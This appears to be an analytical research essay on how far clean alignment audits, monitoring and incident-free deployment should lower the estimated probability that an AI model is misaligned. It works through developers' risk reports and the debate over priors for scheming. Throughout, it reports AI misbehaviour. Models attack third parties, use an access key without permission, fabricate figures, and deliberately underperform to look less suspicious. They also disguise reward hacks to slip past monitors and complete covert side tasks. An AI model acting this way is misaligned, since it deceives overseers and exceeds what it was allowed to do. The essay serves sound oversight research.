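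| Faulty models that passed but caused no known incident | Faulty models that audits stopped | Miss rate | Share of the 20 passed models that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 24 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 30% |
| 7 | 0 | 100% | 50% |

All four rows fit the same three incidents. To choose between them, we need to know how many clean audits there were, how many faulty models the audits stopped, and how many faults nobody has noticed. Developers can supply the first two numbers, although a fault they find and fix early in training may never appear in a public record.

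The number of unnoticed faults is much harder to estimate. Anthropic tried to notify the organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither of the two it reached had detected the activity. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low. It was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". That was reasonable to consider, but an early version of the same model had already attacked a third party in a test, and nobody knew. METR did suspect that it had missed other worrying behaviours.

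The number of known faults also depends on when people look. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes six cases of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI published in September 2026. OpenAI discovered at least three on the same day, 25 May. In one, a model used an exposed access key without permission and then made up the figures it had failed to find. In another, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file in its answer. The shared date more likely reflects a review of the records than a burst of misbehaviour. A developer that searches harder will report more cases, even if its models are no worse than other developers' models.

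Incidents also depend on broken or absent safeguards. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. It also found that the classifiers that block hacking in its released models would have stopped the three incidents it tested them on. With working safeguards, the same models would have had no incidents on record despite having the same faults.

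Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately rather than by accident, again without the cyber safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorised actions.

Six months without a known incident is only weak evidence that a model is sound. As a rough example, suppose a faulty model has a 50% chance of meeting circumstances that trigger the fault in that time, safeguards then have a 20% chance of failing, and someone has a 50% chance of noticing the harm. The chance of a known incident is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. If sound models almost never cause one, six months without a known incident has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95, which lowers a 10% probability of the fault only to about 9.5%. A known incident would be much stronger evidence, raising the same 10% to about 85% if a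 sound model has a 0.1% chance of causing one.

Developers can learn more from a quiet period by counting attempts at harm as well as actual harm. If monitors notice 90% of attempts, including those that safeguards block, they have a 45% chance of recording one by the faulty model within six months. Six months without a recorded attempt would then lower the probability of the fault from 10% to about 5.8%.

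## How developers' risk reports combine priors with clean audits

Before a release, a developer has to combine the audit with everything else it knows about the model. Anthropic did this at length in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. We can sort most of the update's argument into a prior, a miss rate and an audit result, although it contains no odds formula or overall probability.

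Anthropic assesses separately whether the model would attempt something that could lead to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or planting backdoors in code, and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. The audit bears on the first question, and mainly addresses coherent misalignment, in which a model pursues a bad goal consistently across most of what it does. Anthropic considers the audit weaker evidence about context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations.

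| Part of the calculation | Evidence | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Experience with earlier models, checks on training | "Moderately strong" belief that training would not produce coherent bad goals |
| Miss rate | Tests of secret-keeping and hidden reasoning, exercises with planted faults | Moderate confidence that the model could not hide such goals throughout the assessment |
| Result | Alignment assessment, including trial use inside the company | No sign of coherent bad goals, but some reckless workarounds |
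| Posterior | All of the above | Moderate confidence that the model has no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk |

Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for previous models. It's hard to know what probabilities phrases like "very low" and "moderate confidence" stand for. If "moderate confidence" means 80%, there is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous tendency nobody knows about, and if it means 95%, the chance is 5%.

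Anthropic's monitoring found the model being dishonest about its workarounds, or making them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. Anthropic saw no connection to a hidden goal. But we would expect a model with a hidden goal to conceal things at least sometimes, so these cases are slight evidence that the model has one.

### What the checks on training add to the prior

Some kinds of misalignment should leave traces in training. If training rewards a model for cheating, for example, the cheating should show up in the records. Anthropic tested its monitors on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The monitors caught about 90% of the examples often enough to count as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview had one attempt at disguising hacks that the monitors reliably caught, none of the hacks fell below that threshold.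 When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below it.

Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might reward seeking power. An early version of Mythos Preview scored every task on a scale up to 100, and none scored above 18. Staff reviewed every task that scored above 5 and found nothing worrying. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't include such tasks by mistake. It is weaker evidence that the model wasn't already misaligned, because an early version of the model did most of the scoring and, if misaligned, might have scored dishonestly.

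Other kinds of misalignment might show no signs during training. For example, a model could behave well in training to hide its aims. Checks on training provide little evidence about that possibility, so the prior for it has to come from somewhere else.

### Whether the model could have hidden its aims

Anthropic expects a low miss rate mainly because Mythos Preview seems bad at keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it reasoned at length, up from roughly zero for earlier models. In another test, an investigator model tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and no recent Claude model could reliably keep it secret. Mythos Preview was also bad at performing a harmless action at a chosen low rate, which a model would need to do if it planned to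 misbehave on one random input in 100,000.

If these results carry over to hidden goals, the audit could be very powerful. A misaligned model with a 99% chance of getting through any one session without giving itself away would have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 independent sessions. But the sessions may not be independent, because a model that can pursue its goal without writing about it might not give itself away in any of them.

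The finding that the model can't hide things is also a kind of clean result, since Anthropic looked for strong covert abilities and found few. A scheming model would have a motive to fail such tests. In one transcript from a separate test, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse answer to look less suspicious. Anthropic replies that scores on the side tasks rose plausibly from one generation to the next, and that faking such a score would take more skill than the model seems to have. This argument is reasonable but still circular, and Anthropic admits it can't rule out deliberate underperformance.

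A training error also affected this part of the argument. In about 8% of training episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's written reasoning. This may have taught the model to write reasoning that would score well, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it did.

### The continuity argument

Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide a coherent bad goal across a huge volume of real use. Nobody saw signs of such a goal, so those models probably had none. Mythos Preview came from a broadly similar process, so Anthropic concludes that it probably has none either.

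The inference about the old models is fairly strong if they really were that bad at hiding. The inference from old models to the new one depends on how similar they are. Let s be the probability that the new model is similar in the ways that matter, q the chance of misalignment if it is, and u the chance if it isn't. Then:

prior = s × q + (1 − s) × u

Suppose q is 0.5% and u is 10%. If s is 90%, the prior is 1.45%. If s is 50%, the prior is 5.25%, and most of that comes from the possibility that the old record is irrelevant. Anthropic made this sort of adjustment, without numbers, when it gave the continuity argument less weight than before because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases.

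Anthropic also names two cases where the argument works badly. Someone might have corrupted one particular model's training data, or a model might have decided to wait many months before acting because it couldn't risk getting caught. Anthropic thinks such waiting is very unlikely in Opus 4.6 or any weaker model, because some earlier model should have tried the same strategy and visibly failed. But this reason is also weaker when capability jumps from one generation to the next.

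The argument will probably get weaker over time. If each generation of models hides things a little better than the last, its clean record will be weaker evidence about its own goals, and therefore about its successor's.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In its first report of this kind, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned autonomous actions. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 listed experience with earlier models as a reason for a low prior, and the Mythos Preview update did the same. Learning from earlier models is legitimate, but people risk treating "the earlier models were aligned" as something they observed, when they inferred it partly from earlier clean audits.

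Suppose there is a 10% chance that a training method makes every model misaligned and a 90% chance that it makes none misaligned. Four successive models from this method pass audits that each miss 20% of misaligned models and raise no false alarms. If the misses are independent, the probability that the method produces misaligned models falls to 0.02%. But if 15 of those 20 percentage points come from a weakness that all four audits share, as in the earlier example of dependent tests, the probability falls only to 1.6%. In that case, using 0.02% as the prior for a fifth model would understate the risk by a factor of about 90.

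Evidence can also be counted twice within a single report. Anthropic relies on trial use inside the company as part of the alignment assessment, as its main answer to evaluation awareness, and as its main evidence against context-dependent misalignment. It can cite this evidence in all three places, but a reader should multiply by its likelihood ratio only once. A likelihood ratio of 0.27 lowers a probability of 10% to 2.9%. Applying it twice would wrongly lower the probability to 0.8%.

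The best reply is that long and varied use supplies separate evidence. Real work isn't a test, so a model can't recognise it as one. Use can therefore reveal misalignment that every audit would miss because of a shared weakness. In the example with four audits, suppose real use would expose half of the misaligned models that the audits miss for this reason. If no misalignment then appeared in use, its probability would fall from 1.6% to about 0.8%. No number of further audits with the same weakness could lower it that far.

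However, uneventful use is informative only if somebody would have noticed an event. Anthropic took about seven months to find the early Opus 4.6 attack. The attack looked like recklessness rather than the pursuit of a hidden goal, so it doesn't refute the continuity argument. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to Anthropic's slowness in finding such break-ins and asks, "So, are you sure you would notice?" Mythos Preview's record was also less varied than its predecessors' because Anthropic had released it only to a limited set of customers.

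Anthropic argues that monitoring would notice attacks because a model that attacked at all would probably attack more than once. Even if a model chose its rate of attack to maximise the chance of exactly one attack over many opportunities, it would have about a 63% chance of attacking either never or at least twice. But that 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack, and if such a model attacks at least once, the chance of a second attack is only 42%. Anthropic's stronger argument is that the model probably can't tune its rate so finely. A model that attacked three times on average would have an 84% chance of attacking more than once, given that it attacked at all.

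### The dispute over the prior

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the best-known estimates of how likely scheming is before any audit. He defined a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

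He took the possibility seriously partly because of a counting argument. A model with almost any long-term goal could infer that behaving well in training would help it pursue that goal later. Many more goals would therefore lead to high scores through scheming than through honesty. If training selects a high-scoring model without favouring honest ones, scheming looks fairly likely.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that neural networks almost never generalise, because far more functions fit a set of training examples and fail on new ones than fit both. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

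Their objection seems right about counting alone. Training favours some solutions heavily over others, so the number of possible schemers means little until we know which goals training favours. But the objection doesn't justify 0.1% by itself, because training might favour scheming for some other reason. A defender of the counting argument could also give simpler goals more weight, and then argue that many simple goals lead to scheming. Nobody can yet measure how strongly training favours different goals in a large model.

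More recent statements haven't settled the matter. Redwood Research used a 20% prior for scheming as an illustration, while Anthropic in 2026 leaned towards a lower probability without giving a number. thezvi criticises many of Anthropic's arguments but agrees with its August claim that its current models are very unlikely to have unknown, severe misalignment across many situations.

Suppose two readers see the same clean audit. One starts at Carlsmith's 25% and the other at 1%, which is still ten times the figure from Belrose and Pope. With the ratio of 0.27 estimated from the January game, the first reader ends at about 8% and the second at about 0.3%. Both could be reasonable if the first wanted to delay the release and the second did not.

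After the audit, the first reader's odds are still 33 times the second's, because both readers multiplied their odds by the same number. To agree, they would need evidence about how training shapes goals, or an audit so powerful that both posteriors become negligible.

The ratio of 0.27 is also generous here, because that game involved overt saboteurs rather than schemers. Using the ratio of 0.63, which allowed for an even chance that the measured power doesn't transfer, gives posteriors of 17% and 0.6%.

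Carlsmith's 25% estimate also applies only to models sophisticated enough to scheme. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance that a given model is that sophisticated, and treats scheming by weaker models as negligible, should start at 10% rather than 25%. But that reader can't then use the model's poor secret-keeping again to argue that the audit would have caught a schemer, because the 10% already accounts for the chance that the model is too weak to scheme. The reader needs the audit's miss rate for schemers that are sophisticated enough.

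### What changed in the August risk report

Anthropic set out the argument more formally in an August report covering Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The report distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, and divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent misalignment.

Four sub-claims support the conclusion that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and the training that Anthropic actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely". These read like four posteriors, so a reader shouldn't multiply them. Suppose the prior is 10% and each of two independent lines of evidence would lower it to 2.9% alone. Together they would lower it to 0.8%. Multiplying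 2.9% by 2.9% would give 0.08%, which is too low because it counts the low prior twice.

Anthropic was more worried about evaluation awareness in August than in April. In April, it had called the risk that awareness undermined its conclusions low, because it had data from real use and because suppressing awareness inside the model had only modest effects. In August, Kumari reports, it acknowledged that models might understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would make it less certain that the models couldn't exploit gaps in the monitoring. Anthropic therefore intends to also keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as arguments based on monitoring after deployment.

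Multiple lines of evidence help only to the extent that they fail independently. A model that understood its situation well could behave well in tests and also evade monitoring. More broadly, thezvi notes that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would also fail if models turned out to have strong covert abilities.

He also disputes the claim that awareness only partly undermines the assessment, arguing that it would do so "a lot more" if the model were dangerously misaligned. He is right to condition on misalignment, because the miss rate concerns only misaligned models. Similar reasoning applies to his doubts about mitigation. If pervasive misalignment got past the audit and the training checks, we should expect the remaining safeguards to do worse than usual against it.

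Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from "very low" to "low". It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the later system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty. Raising the rating was sensible in Bayesian terms because the incidents were evidence about the models and also showed that Anthropic's audits and searches had missed things, which should make earlier clean results count for less.

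Outside reviewers have broadly accepted the ratings while criticising the arguments for them. METR (2026) accepted the rating for Opus 4.6 but thought several supporting claims were weak and recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says METR questioned the August report's method but affirmed that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the August report for METR, called their review relatively lightweight. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Such agreement is useful, but reviewers who work from the developer's report may miss what the developer missed.

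### What readers need in order to use their own prior

Two readers who disagree about the prior can still use the same report if it states the likelihood ratio. In April, Anthropic nearly did this for its monitors, though not for its audit. It published how often the monitors flagged several kinds of bad behaviour and how often they flagged ordinary internal work. If we treat the flags on ordinary work as false alarms, we can calculate the likelihood ratio for the absence of a flag.

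| What the monitor examined | Bad cases flagged | Ordinary work flagged | Ratio when there is no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output only: invented misaligned reasoning | 72% | 1.2% | 0.28 |
| Model's output only: side tasks chosen for stealth | 96% | 1.2% | 0.04 |
| Prompts and output: successful hidden side tasks | 93% | 1% | 0.07 |
| Prompts and output: best attack a human tester devised | about 0% | 1% | about 1 |

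These ratios apply to single outputs or transcripts, not to whole models. The table is still far more useful than an average would be, because it can greatly reassure a reader who expects clumsy misbehaviour but not one who worries about the best attack. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find that attack unaided, a judgement readers can accept or reject separately.

An audit report could give the same information for each kind of misalignment it claims to test. Suppose a developer's auditors flagged 24 of 30 overt saboteurs, 3 of 30 models trained to conceal their aims, and 2 of 40 sound controls. Using the same cautious estimate as for the auditing games, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.24 for overt sabotage and 0.94 for concealed misalignment. A reader who started at 25% for concealed misalignment would therefore drop only to 24%. The developer should also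 publish the threshold for an alarm and say how closely the exercise matched the real audit, since the rates depend on both.

The prior belongs in a separate part of the report, with the earlier audits, periods of use and training checks it is based on. Readers could then substitute their own prior and still use the audit, and could check that no evidence is counted in both the prior and the audit.

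Readers also need to know which arguments could fail for the same reason. Claude models score the audits and monitor both training and internal use, so if they tend to overlook other Claude models' misbehaviour, that could weaken all three. Anthropic checked for this by spending tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of them picked without relying on the models' scores, and found few important cases that the models had missed.

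The most useful number a risk report could add would be an estimate of the chance that a misaligned model can hide from every line of evidence at once. Suppose there are four lines of evidence. Sound models and misaligned models that can hide always pass all four, while a misaligned model that can't hide has an independent 30% chance of passing each. If 10% of misaligned models can hide, four clean results lower a 10% probability of misalignment to 1.2%. If the report states its estimate of how many misaligned models can hide, a reader who thinks 30% is more realistic can redo the calculation and get 3.3%.
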